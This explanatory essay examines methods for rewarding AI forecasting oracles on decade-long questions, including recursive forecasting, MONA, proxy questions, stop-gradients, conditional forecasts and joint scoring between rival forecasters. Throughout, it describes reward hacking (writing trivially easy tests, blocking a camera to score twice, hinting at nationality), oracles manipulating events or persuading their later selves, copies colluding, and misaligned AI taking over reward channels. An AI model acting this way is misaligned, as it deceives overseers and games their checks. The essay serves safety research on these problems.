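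The rule is bearable for one-week questions. If people ask 1,000 questions a year and each has a 1% chance of erasure, an erasure comes after about five weeks of use on average and starts a one-week pause, so people could use oracles about 84% of the time. With ten-year questions, five weeks of use would lead to a ten-year pause, and people could use oracles about 1% of the time. Drawing once for each year's questions, instead of once per question, would make pauses much rarer, but developers would wait a century on average for the first erasure and another ten years for its scores.

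## Replacing the late outcome with earlier rewards

Erasure and the low-bandwidth oracle both leave a developer waiting until 2036 to score a forecast on the debt question. Grading the forecast immediately avoids the wait but can produce long-range forecasts that are polished and wrong, like those of Requiem, the imaginary model in Arun's essay. An oracle graded this way can gain by impressing the grader, rather than by influencing events as it could if it were scored on a distant outcome.

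A developer could look for an early reward that still depends on accuracy, such as agreement with a crowd's forecast or logical consistency between answers. Arun proposes rewarding agreement with the model's own later forecasts. MONA, the method from Farquhar and colleagues, rewards each step according to an overseer's judgement of it.

### Recursive forecasting

Arun's proposal, which Redwood Research published in 2026, breaks one long forecast into a chain of short ones. In the example, a developer wants to know in August who will win an election on 7 November:

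1. On 7 August, the model predicts the forecast it will give on 7 September.
2. On 7 September, it predicts the forecast it will give on 7 October. The developer rewards the August answer for being close to this one.
3. On 7 October, it forecasts the election itself, and the developer rewards the September answer for being close to that.
4. On 7 November, the developer scores the October answer on the result.

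Suppose the candidate has a 60% chance in August, and a debate will move the honest September forecast to either 75% or 45%, with equal probability. If the model forecasts 60% in August, its squared error against the September forecast will be 0.0225 either way. If it forecasts 75%, the error will be 0 or 0.09, an average of 0.045. The August forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible September forecasts, which is 60%.

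The argument for honesty starts with the last answer before the election and works backwards. The October answer does best if it is an honest forecast of the result. The September answer does best if it predicts that honest forecast, and the August answer if it predicts September's. If the model expects a later answer to contain a mistake, it should also expect its later self to have a reason to correct the mistake, provided the later self is capable enough to notice it.

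Each answer's incentivized episode is now one month instead of three. The debt question would need a chain of about 120 monthly forecasts. The model that answered in December 2026 could receive its reward in January 2027, while it was still in use.

The monthly reward is also less noisy. Suppose the honest forecast is 50% and a developer wants to know whether 50% or 60% is the better report. If the developer scored both reports against the outcomes, it would take about 400 questions for the average difference in score to reach two standard errors. Scoring them against the next month's forecast would take only about 16 questions, if honest forecasts typically move by 10 percentage points in a month.

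However, only the last reward depends on the event. A model that forecasts 80% every month for ten years gets a perfect reward on the first 119 links of the debt chain, whether or not 80% was reasonable. Arun calls the final score essential because without it the model could give any answers that agreed with each other. A model that learns only from the rewards it has received can't work backwards from the final score before it arrives, though one that already understands the whole chain can.

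A developer could partly make up for this by running chains on shorter questions at the same time. The model would learn the last link from one-month questions, the last two from two-month questions, and so on. But a mistake that matters only over a decade, such as expecting governments to cut spending sooner than they do, could go uncorrected until the first ten-year chains ended.

People had proposed similar chains for human forecasters. *Iterative Prediction Markets* considers a bet that nobody will discover faster-than-light travel before 2030. With more than six years to wait, a bettor who pays 90 cents for a near-certain dollar earns only about 1.5% a year. The proposed solution is a series of yearly markets, each predicting the next. In the discussion of *Higher-order forecasts*, one reader replied that ordinary markets already work this way if they have enough trading, because a trader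 who expects the price to rise can buy now and sell next week. Another warned that markets about other markets are generally easier to manipulate than markets about events.

### Temporal-difference learning

Recursive forecasting closely resembles temporal-difference learning, a standard family of methods for training by reward. These methods update an estimate using a later estimate, so they don't have to wait for the end of a long task. The update is

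*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + α[*r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)]

Arun matches the terms to the first link of the election example:

| Term | Meaning in the election example |
|---|---|
| *s* and *s*′ | The situations on 7 August and 7 September |
| *V*(*s*) and *V*(*s*′) | The forecasts on those two dates |
| *r* | 0, because nobody learns the result between them |
| γ | 1, because later results count in full |
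| α | How far one update moves the forecast |

The part in square brackets becomes *V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*), the change in the forecast. If the model's forecast is 60% in August and 70% in September, and α is 0.1, the update raises the August forecast to 61%. At the last link, *r* is 1 if the candidate wins and 0 otherwise, and there is no later forecast to add.

Temporal-difference learning is meant to improve a system's estimates, whereas Arun mainly wants honest answers from a model that can already forecast well but tries only when accuracy affects its reward. Developers would explain to the model how the chain works and why an unbiased forecast is its best strategy. Arun hopes this might work fairly well before any training on the chain.

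### What the chain does to influence

A published August forecast can still change the election. The effect now reaches the August reward through the September forecast. In the worked example, where a forecast *p* gives the event a chance of *f*(*p*), an honest September forecaster takes the reaction to the August forecast into account, so its forecast will be *f*(*p*) on average. The expected penalty for the August answer is then

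(*p* − *f*(*p*))² + *v*

where *v* is the variance of the September forecast, caused by news during the month. When a developer scores a forecast on the event itself, the second term is *f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*)), which the oracle can gain by shrinking.

If the uncertainty resolves in *n* equal monthly shares, *v* is only 1/*n* of the total. The table shows the best first report, assuming that later answers are honest and don't influence the event.

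| Links in the chain | Best first report, influence of 0.3 | Best first report, influence of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (scored on the event) | 37.5% | 100% |
| 3 | 41.3% | 100% |
| 12 | 42.5% | 84.6% |
| 120 | 42.8% | 75.8% |
| Accurate forecast, for comparison | 42.9% | 75% |

A long chain therefore removes most of the incentive to exaggerate, but only if the model maximizes the reward for one link at a time. If it maximizes its total reward over the whole chain, the monthly shares of uncertainty again add up to *f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*)), and it has the same incentive as an oracle scored on the event.

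The chain is also little help in choosing between several forecasts that would each come true. Arun imagines AI companies that ask a shared forecasting system whether their competitors will stay cautious about releasing new models over the next six months. The system predicts that most will speed up. Each company reads this, decides it can't risk falling behind, and speeds up, so the forecast is accurate mainly because the companies read it.

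### Persuading the next forecaster

Recursive forecasting gives the model something new to influence, which is its own next answer. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the next forecaster has an independent view *m* but reads the present forecast *p* and moves a fraction *c* of the way towards it. The next forecast is (1 − *c*)*m* + *cp*, and the squared error of the present one is

(1 − *c*)²(*p* − *m*)²

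The best *p* is still the average value of *m*, so persuasion gives the model no reason to report a false probability. But persuasion lowers the expected penalty for every report. If *m* has a standard deviation of 0.1 and *p* is its average, the expected penalty is 0.01 when the next forecaster ignores the answer (*c* = 0) and 0.0025 when the forecaster moves halfway to *p* (*c* = 0.5). An answer with more convincing reasoning can therefore earn a higher reward than another answer with the same probability.

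Monthly rewards make honest forecasting easier to learn, but they could also teach the persuasive style quickly. With *c* = 0.5, about 15 scored answers in each style would be enough to distinguish it, at two standard errors, from a style with no influence on the next forecaster. With *c* = 0.05, it would take about 1,500. By comparison, in the earlier example with an influence of 0.3 on the event, it took about 61,000 answers of each kind to detect the gain from the best-scoring report.

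The next forecaster loses something by deferring, because this moves its answer away from its own best estimate. The table compares this loss with the error that remains in the earlier answer.

| Fraction *c* | Expected error of the earlier answer | Extra error of the later answer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| 0.25 | 0.0056 | 0.0006 | 0.0063 |
| 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
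| 0.75 | 0.0006 | 0.0056 | 0.0063 |

A later forecaster that maximizes only the reward for its own answer should ignore the earlier answer. But if one model gives both answers and maximizes their total reward, it does best by moving only halfway from the earlier answer to its new estimate. Arun raises the possibility that a model might learn to collude with its later copies to make rewards easier to get, but is unsure how serious the risk is, since it seems hard to influence events just by answering the same question repeatedly. In this example, however, the copies can collude without influencing events, by updating their answers too slowly.

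*Martingale Score* (2025) tests for a related fault. It starts from the rule that a rational forecaster's next revision should average zero, whatever the current forecast is. If someone can predict the direction of the revision from the current forecast alone, the forecaster is holding on to old beliefs or overcorrecting them. The test would miss the persuasion described above when the first forecast is honest, because the next forecast is still equally likely to move up or down, though only half as far as it should.

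A developer could detect this from the size of the changes. When a chain of honest forecasts starts at *p*, the squared changes, including the last jump to 0 or 1, add up to *p*(1 − *p*) on average. In the example with *c* = 0.5, the average total is 0.005 lower than that, so a developer would need many chains to notice the difference.

Developers could also hide the earlier answer from the next forecaster, but if they have published it, its effects will still appear in the news that forecaster reads. They could instead fit the August model to the recorded September forecast rather than reinforce its August answer. The temporal-difference update works this way, treating *V*(*s*′) as a fixed number and giving *V*(*s*) no credit for having changed it. But a model that seeks reward and expects the developers to reinforce successful answers still has a reason to persuade the next forecaster.

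### Other limits of the chain

Small biases can add up along the chain. Arun distinguishes errors that enter once, such as not understanding elections, from errors that enter at every link. Suppose a model has a preference for optimistic forecasts and adds 0.1 percentage points to whatever it expects its next forecast to be. Its election forecast, with three links, is then 0.3 points too high, and its debt forecast, with 120 links, is 12 points too high. Under the Brier score, a constant preference for higher numbers adds up linearly in this way. Arun finds that the bias can grow exponentially under the log score.

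Training seems likely to correct large biases quickly, as Arun expects, because every biased answer misses the next one. But it could easily leave a bias of a tenth of a percentage point in place, because an error that small adds only one millionth to the expected squared error.

Even with short links, the model may expect misaligned AIs to control the final reward. It would then give the answer they want in October, and its August and September answers would predict that answer. Arun suggests using the method mainly for events that will resolve well before any AI takeover. To forecast takeover itself, developers could ask about an early warning sign, such as safety controls starting to fail. The sign has to come early enough that AIs that take over can't reverse the final reward soon after the model receives it.

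Tampered measurements affect every earlier forecast in the chain in the same way. Developers might ask which auditing technique will work best, and measure this on models they have deliberately made misaligned. Every forecast in the chain will then predict success on those models, even though a technique that does well on them could still miss real misalignment.

As with a promised reward, the model must believe that the developers will carry out the plan, though Arun thinks the method might work almost as well if the model expected a reward only some of the time. The method is meant for models that want reward. If Requiem instead wanted to please the person asking, a chain of accurate rewards wouldn't change its answers until training had changed what it wanted.

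A reader of the proposal made the more basic objection that myopia is useful because a myopic system doesn't plan far ahead, while recursive forecasting builds a far-sighted system out of short-sighted ones. In one sense that is the purpose, since the developers want far-sighted forecasts. But the reward for each answer still depends only on the next month, so the chain doesn't directly reward a ten-year plan. The objection is much stronger if someone uses the forecasts to choose actions. Arun warns against training another AI to get good recursive forecasts, because that AI could learn to tamper with whatever the last link measures. The risk also grows if the forecasting model does other work between its answers.

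### MONA

Farquhar and colleagues replace later results with someone's judgement of them. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step *i*, the agent is trained to maximise only

*r*ᵢ(immediate) + *r*ᵢ(approval)

The reward for each step combines what the step achieves immediately with an overseer's estimate of how much it improves the prospects for the rest of the task. That estimate can't depend on what the step actually leads to. An agent can still learn to take steps whose benefits come much later, but only if the overseer can see why they are useful.

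In one test, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An AI grader rewarded the test cases for being correct, but not for being thorough. With ordinary training, the reward for passing the tests also reinforced how the model had written them, so it learned to write very easy ones. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Lindner, one of MONA's developers, gives the example of a single test that expects zero for an empty list, followed by code that always returns zero. With MONA, the model received a lower measured reward, but its code did better on thorough tests that had been withheld from it.

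Filan asked why the MONA model didn't write easy tests anyway, since they were correct too. Lindner thought the grader probably gave thorough tests slightly higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. MONA removed the reward for setting up an easy second step, but the good result seems to have depended partly on the grader scoring trivial tests lower.

In the loan test, the MONA model reached about the best score possible without using nationality, while the ordinarily trained model scored higher by hinting at nationality. In the grid world with the camera, some horizons still produced the intended behaviour when the approval contained random errors. Lindner told Filan that random errors are fairly harmless, and that an overseer who consistently errs in one direction could cause more trouble.

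*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines what happens when the approval comes from a trained model. In Farquhar and colleagues' published data, an agent with ordinary training blocked the camera and scored twice 91.5% of the time. An agent trained with ideal approval never did this, and it completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath's best agent with learned approval also never cheated, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

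An agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to cheat, so the zero cheating rate is weak evidence of safety. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, versus about a million in the original work, and ran most versions only once. Longer training might bring back the competence, the cheating or both.

Even with good approval, MONA can keep an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first took it for a mistake, so an overseer might not have approved it, and a MONA agent might never have learned it. A MONA agent can still improve on its overseer, because people can often recognise a good idea they wouldn't have had. Lindner compared this to reading a student's research proposal. Farquhar and colleagues developed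 MONA for systems whose plans people can't follow, and they don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still catch and correct those systems' cheating.

### How far MONA carries over to forecasting

A forecast is a single step, and MONA doesn't prevent cheating within one step. If an overseer approves the debt forecast as soon as the oracle gives it, nothing that happens between 2026 and 2036 can affect the reward. But the oracle can still increase its reward by giving the answer the overseer finds most convincing. Requiem's developers graded its long-range forecasts in much the same way.

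Suppose the overseer thinks the debt has a 60% chance of passing the threshold, and rewards the oracle for being close to that number. An oracle that knows the chance is 80% does best by saying 60%. If it can change the overseer's mind with a good explanation, it can do better by saying 80%, but an equally persuasive explanation for a false number would earn the same reward. People can check an oracle's sources and arithmetic, so approval might teach it to reason carefully. But the overseer needs a good forecast of their own to judge whether 80% is better than 70%.

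Farquhar and colleagues consider letting the overseer consult a better predictor, such as a prediction market. This lets MONA reward better forecasting, but it also makes the reward depend on expected outcomes again. In the loan test, traders might notice the hidden hint about nationality and predict a high score. The overseer would then reward the hint without knowing it was there.

Filan and Lindner discussed how relying on an overseer's approval can go wrong when the overseer can predict that a step will lead to a high reward but not the bad way the agent will get it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward won't approve the step for that reason, and one who sees exactly how the agent will get it can reject the step. For example, if traders in a market expected an alarming debt forecast to frighten lenders, they would raise the market's estimate of the debt at once. An overseer who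 saw only the new price might approve the forecast as accurate.

MONA is more useful for the work that leads up to a forecast. An agent might spend a week searching, writing to experts and running calculations, and its developers could reward each step without letting the final score reinforce them all. Lindner advises choosing the longest step in which the agent couldn't do catastrophic harm. The time an oracle takes to answer is a poor guide to how much harm it could do, because an answer written in a minute can affect a government's borrowing for years.

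### Short-term proxy questions

A developer could also score the oracle on a proxy, a different question that resolves sooner. Tereick's *Creating short term proxies for long term forecasts* gives the example of using whether an AI will win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by some date as a proxy for whether AI will have superhuman abilities at a broad range of mental tasks by a much later one. A perfect proxy would come true if and only if the distant event later did. Tereick judges imperfect proxies by how often they come true when the distant event does, and how often they don't when it doesn't. He suggests that experts in the subject write the proxies and skilled forecasters supply the probabilities.

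For the debt question, the proxy might be whether the debt grows faster than national income in 2027. If the oracle gives this a 70% chance, and gives the 2036 event a 90% chance if it happens and 50% if it doesn't, its long-range forecast is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78%

The developer can score the 70% at the end of 2027, but not the 90% or the 50%, which contain most of the long-range judgement. The oracle also has a year to influence the proxy.

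Tereick suggests rewarding the unscored numbers by comparing forecasters with each other. For each forecaster, the organiser picks two others at random and finds which of them gave the closer probability for the proxy. If that person's estimate of the link between the proxy and the distant event isn't also the closer of the two, the organiser penalises the original forecaster. The method relies on forecasters learning about the same underlying facts separately. Several copies of one oracle would tend to agree about the link between the 2027 proxy and the 2036 event even if they were all wrong.

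## Scoring rules that remove the gain from influence

A developer who doesn't trust an early substitute for the 2036 outcome can still base the reward on that outcome and change what the oracle gains from influencing it. Researchers have tried three ways to remove the gain from making an event more certain: ignoring that gain when they update the model, asking for a separate forecast for each way people might respond, and scoring forecasters against each other.

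### Treating the outcome as a constant

In the worked example, where *f*(*p*) is the event's chance after a forecast of *p* and *b* is the answer's influence, raising the forecast slightly changes the oracle's average Brier reward at the rate

2(*f*(*p*) − *p*) + *b*(2*p* − 1)

The term 2(*f*(*p*) − *p*) is the incentive to be accurate, and it pulls the forecast towards the event's actual chance. The term *b*(2*p* − 1) is the incentive to influence the event, because the oracle earns 2*p* − 1 more if the event happens than if it doesn't.

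A stop-gradient, a command in machine-learning software, removes the influence term by making the training program treat the outcome *y* as a constant when it calculates how to adjust the model. The program then moves the forecast *p* towards *y* in proportion to 2(*y* − *p*), without accounting for the possibility that a different forecast would have led to a different outcome.

With an influence of 0.6, the accurate forecast is 75%. The influence term there is 0.3, so ordinary training would keep pushing the forecast up until it reached 100%. With a stop-gradient, training pushes the forecast up by 0.5 when the event happens, which is three times in four, and down by 1.5 when it doesn't. These pushes cancel, so the forecast stays at 75%. The developer doesn't need to know how strong the influence is.

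Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, show that this kind of training settles on fixed points, where the forecast is accurate after people react to it. Training settles on a particular fixed point only if, near that point, raising the forecast by one percentage point adds less than one point to the event's probability. In the bank example, 60% fails this test, and the update does not favour 10% over 90%.

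The alternatives have their own difficulties. Oesterheld and colleagues note that their scoring rules for yes-or-no questions, which keep the error small, still make an oracle prefer either the highest or the lowest fixed point. Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range, which leaves it nothing to choose, but proper scoring rules are hard to extend to ranges. Treutlein and Hudson prefer an oracle that doesn't optimise its choice of fixed point, though they think the safest oracles would forecast only things they can't influence.

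The protection a stop-gradient gives is also easy to lose. Treutlein and Hudson point out that the influence term returns when developers reinforce whole written answers according to their scores, as they usually do with language-model forecasters. It also returns if developers search over training settings and keep those that produced the best total score.

Switching from one ordinary scoring rule to another does not remove the gain from influencing events. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares several strictly proper rules as rewards for language models, holding the rest of the training setup fixed, but none of these rules removes that gain.

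A developer could instead read the forecast from the probability the model gives to "yes" as its next word and fit that probability to the recorded outcome. This works as a stop-gradient for the final number. But if the model reasons in writing first and the developer reinforces reasoning that led to good scores, the model could still learn to influence events through that reasoning.

Averaging many people's forecasts also brings the published forecast close to a fixed point. Treutlein and Hudson show this for a simple prediction market that publishes a weighted average of its traders' forecasts. The result holds because each trader has little influence on the published number. Suppose a developer publishes the average of ten forecasts about the event with an influence of 0.6. Each forecaster then does best by forecasting about 79%, while a forecaster working alone does best by forecasting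 100%. This protection disappears if the ten forecasters coordinate.

### Forecasts conditional on the response

A stop-gradient can't help when no accurate forecast exists. In the Covid example, where any forecast above one half triggers social distancing that always works, training would push the forecast down whenever it was above one half and up otherwise.

Boeken and colleagues avoid this problem by asking for the chance of many cases if the policy makers order distancing and the chance if they don't. The accurate answers are 0% and 100%. The policy makers read them and order distancing, and few people fall ill, as forecast. The answers still affect the policy makers' decision, but they don't affect the chance of many cases given that decision.

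For this to work, the variables in the condition must block every path from the forecast to the outcome. If people who read an alarming forecast stay at home without being told to, the forecast affects case numbers through a path that the distancing order doesn't block. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which variables can affect which others, blocking every path is both necessary and sufficient to guarantee that an accurate forecast exists.

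A hidden common cause can also violate the condition. Suppose a government cuts spending either because the oracle's debt forecast was alarming or because its own officials expect a recession. If the forecast was not alarming and the government cut spending anyway, a recession is probably coming, and recessions raise debt. So the chance of high debt given spending cuts still depends on the oracle's forecast.

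Delay makes all of this harder. People hardly have time to react before next week's interest rate decision. For the debt question, suppose the government picks one of three budgets each year and lenders react in one of two ways. That makes six possible sequences after one year, 36 after two and about 60 million after ten. Only one of these sequences can happen, so the outcome in 2036 can test the forecast for only that one.

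The conditions also leave much less to forecast, because they specify every budget and interest rate until 2036, and these are most of what determines the debt. A finance ministry can choose its own budgets but not how lenders react, so it would still need to know which of the 60 million sequences to expect.

If the developer uses broader conditions instead, the forecaster can still have some influence on the outcome. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks for forecasts about nearby restaurants without specifying what the professor would order. By predicting that the professor won't enjoy a restaurant, the forecaster could lead them to order something cheap there.

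### Steering the response

Blocking every path guarantees that an accurate forecast exists, but an ordinary scoring rule may still reward an inaccurate one. As in the earlier example of the two jobs, a forecaster can gain by making a false forecast that steers people away from the option that is harder to predict, because nobody checks that forecast once they reject the option.

The forecaster may even gain by lying about the option people do take. Suppose a ministry will adopt an austerity plan only if the forecaster gives at most a 5% chance that the debt will pass the threshold under the plan. The true chance is 10% with the plan and 50% without it. If the forecaster honestly reports 10%, the ministry rejects the plan and the average Brier reward is −0.25. If it reports 5%, the ministry adopts the plan and the average reward is about −0.09. Boeken and colleagues prove that practically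 no ordinary scoring rule rules out cases like this if nothing restricts how people respond to forecasts.

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) describes a family of such results, in which a proper score conflicts with the decision that depends on the report. One known way to avoid this conflict, from work by Chen and colleagues, is for the decision maker to choose at random, giving every option some chance, and to weight the scores of unlikely options more heavily. If the ministry took a plan only 1% of the time, that plan's score would be multiplied by 100. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to taking a terrible option if it is chosen at random, and this seems especially true of a plan that lasts ten years.

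Boeken and colleagues propose two remedies. One rewards the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the decision maker, plus a small bonus for accuracy. Suppose the ministry values keeping the debt below the threshold at 1 and failing at 0, and picks whichever option has the better forecast. The austerity plan is worth 0.9 on average, and doing without it is worth 0.5. If the accuracy bonus can't exceed 0.3, a forecaster that steers the ministry away from the plan loses 0.4 on average and gains at most 0.3 from the bonus. The developer has to know in advance roughly how much the options differ in value, or the bonus might be too large.

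This rewards honesty, but it gives the oracle a direct interest in the debt staying low until 2036. The point of using an oracle was to avoid such interests. Hudson adds that the decision maker's values are hard to write down, and that the method can fail if the outcome changes those values or stops people from reporting them honestly.

The other remedy removes the event's uncertainty from the score. The oracle is then penalized only for inaccuracy, (*p* − *f*(*p*))², and has no reason to make events more certain. With an influence of 0.6, its penalty would be 0.01 for reporting 100% and zero for the accurate 75%. This works even if the conditions don't block every path of influence, as long as some accurate forecast exists.

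Nobody can see *f*(*p*) directly, so Boeken and colleagues estimate the inaccuracy from repeated cases. If the oracle gives the same forecast *p* for *n* cases under the same condition, and the event happens in a fraction *h* of them, the estimated penalty is

(*h* − *p*)² − *h*(1 − *h*)/(*n* − 1)

If the oracle forecasts 70% for each of ten similar cases and the event happens in five, the estimate is 0.04 − 0.028 = 0.012. Individual estimates can be far off, and even negative, but they are right on average, which is enough to make honest forecasting the oracle's best strategy.

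The formula needs at least two cases under each condition. A hospital could collect them, because it treats many similar patients. The debt question covers only one country in one year, 2036, and other countries would be poor substitutes, since they share the same recessions and their lenders may react differently. Boeken and colleagues also warn that the assumption that the conditions block every path may be hard to justify.

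### Scoring two forecasters against each other

Hudson's joint scoring rule doesn't require repeated cases or a statement of what the decision maker values. It uses two or more forecasters, and works like this with two:

1. Each forecaster says how likely each outcome is under each option.
2. For each option, the decision maker goes by whichever forecast is more favourable, and then takes the option that looks best.
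3. When the outcome is known, each forecaster's score for that option is calculated with an ordinary proper scoring rule.
4. Each forecaster receives its own score minus the other's.

The two rewards always add up to zero. If the chosen option is easy to predict, both forecasters score well and the advantage cancels.

Suppose a ministry wants to keep the debt below the threshold. The debt has a 40% chance of passing it under plan A and an 80% chance under plan B. A single forecaster scored with the Brier score would average −0.24 if the ministry took plan A and −0.16 if it took plan B, so the forecaster gains by making plan A look worse than plan B. The table shows what happens with two forecasters.

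| Forecaster 1 reports | Forecaster 2 reports | Plan the ministry takes | Forecaster 1's average reward | Forecaster 2's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 40%, B 80% | A 40%, B 80% | A | 0 | 0 |
| A 90%, B 80% | A 40%, B 80% | A | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| A 40%, B 20% | A 40%, B 80% | B | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| A 90%, B 80% | A 90%, B 80% | B | 0 | 0 |

If only one forecaster lies, it loses. If both make plan A look terrible, the ministry chooses plan B, but this shared lie is unstable because either forecaster could gain 0.25 by telling the truth about plan A.

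Hudson's main theorem covers two or more forecasters who all know the true probabilities. Whenever no forecaster can gain by changing its own report, the decision maker takes the option they would have chosen with full information, and every forecast about that option is honest. Forecasts about rejected options may still be wrong, because nobody scores them. But a forecaster that is wildly wrong about a rejected option takes a risk, since a rival could make that option look just good enough to be taken and then outscore the first forecaster.

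Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all options, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this, so a developer is unlikely to get the same protection by accident.

The method can handle a long list of options. A ministry that picks one of three budgets each year for ten years has 59,049 possible plans. It could split them into two halves, ask what would happen if it then chose from each half, keep the better half and repeat. Sixteen comparisons would leave one plan. But the method covers only the ministry's own choices, so if lenders react to the published forecast, the forecast can still change the debt under every plan.

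The same subtraction works for a single unconditional forecast. Suppose one oracle publishes *p*, and an equally capable rival then makes a hidden forecast that takes the publication into account. The rival forecasts *f*(*p*), so the published oracle's average reward is −(*p* − *f*(*p*))². With an influence of 0.6, the published oracle does best by publishing 75%. As with a stop-gradient, every fixed point earns the same reward.

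Joint scoring also helps when the delay is long, because oracles with similar forecasts have little stake in the outcome while they wait. Under the plain Brier score, an 80% forecast leaves the oracle with a stake of 0.6 in the event happening. Under the joint rule, that stake is twice the difference between the two forecasts. If both oracles said 80%, neither has any stake in the outcome for the next ten years. If one said 80% and the other 75%, the stake is 0.1.

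### Experiments and later work

In the toy experiments, Hudson set up the competition in two ways. In one, a model competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In the other, Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network so that the same model produced two slightly different forecasts.

Both versions kept models from learning to manipulate the simulated user, but they differed in how well they removed manipulation that models had already learned. Competing against an identical copy worked about as well as putting a stop-gradient on the user's choice, because the influence cancels exactly and leaves almost the same update. The version with differing forecasts removed the manipulation faster and more completely. Hudson suspects that this version led the user to try a wider range of actions. The simulated user responded immediately, so these experiments provide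 no evidence about delays.

*Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) extends the idea to deciding which outcomes to forecast. In its example, a manager is choosing between old and new software. The old software looks slightly better if the forecast separates minor failures from major ones, but the new software looks better if the forecast groups all failures together. A forecaster could therefore change the decision without giving a false probability.

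Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can reliably make a single forecaster provide the simplest set of outcomes that contains everything relevant to the decision. They propose adding a second forecaster, who may split the first forecaster's set of outcomes more finely. If the split changes the decision, the second forecaster gains and the first loses. They tested this with models that chose which pixels of a handwritten digit to show a judge, and with language models that chose tests to help a weaker judge compare two pieces of code. Neither experiment involved forecasting real events.

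### Unequal knowledge and collusion

The theorem depends on the forecasters having the same knowledge. Suppose the true chances of high debt are 40% under plan A and 45% under plan B, but forecaster 2 wrongly puts plan B's at 90%. Forecaster 1 can make the ministry choose plan B, the worse plan, by forecasting 39% for it. Forecaster 1's error is small and its rival's is large, so it gains about 0.20 on average. Its best strategy is to steer people towards the option its rival forecasts least accurately.

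Training can close a gap in knowledge, but on ten-year questions the scores needed for that training take ten years to arrive. Two copies of the same model would start with the same knowledge. Random differences in their reasoning could still matter, though probably less than the differences between rival companies' models.

Using two copies of the same model as forecasters raises the problem of collusion. Their combined reward is always zero, so they can't raise it by colluding, but they can both lie without losing anything, as in the last row of the table. Forecasters have a reason to abandon that arrangement if each could gain by betraying the other. But two copies that reason alike may expect to make the same choice, in which case betrayal gains nothing and every shared strategy earns zero. The reward then gives the model no reason not to act on even a slight preference for plan B.

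If a model can do more than answer questions and its forecast differs from its rival's, it can also win by making events fit its forecast or by giving its rival false information.

### What each remedy removes

The remedies differ in how far they remove the gain from shaping an outcome and the gain from answering favourable questions.

| Remedy | Gain from shaping the outcome | Gain from choosing questions |
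|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradient | Removed from the forecast's own update | Remains if the score also reinforces the choice |
| Conditional forecasts with an ordinary score | Replaced by a gain from steering the response | Remains |
| Conditional forecasts paid by how well things turn out | Replaced by a gain from good outcomes | Remains, and favours questions likely to end well |
| Penalty for inaccuracy alone | Removed | Removed if the forecaster knows the true chances |
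| Joint scoring | Removed if rivals know the same things | Removed if rivals know the same things |

None of them brings the score forward. The developer still has to wait until 2036 to learn whether the debt forecast was good.

Joint scoring could be combined with recursive forecasting, which brings most of the rewards forward. Each month, two forecasters would predict the next month's forecast, and each would receive its own score minus the other's. If the rival is well informed, subtracting its score every month would cancel what a model gains over the whole chain by making the event more certain. When the two disagreed, a forecaster could still gain by persuading the next month's forecaster, and only the final predictions would be scored against the actual debt.
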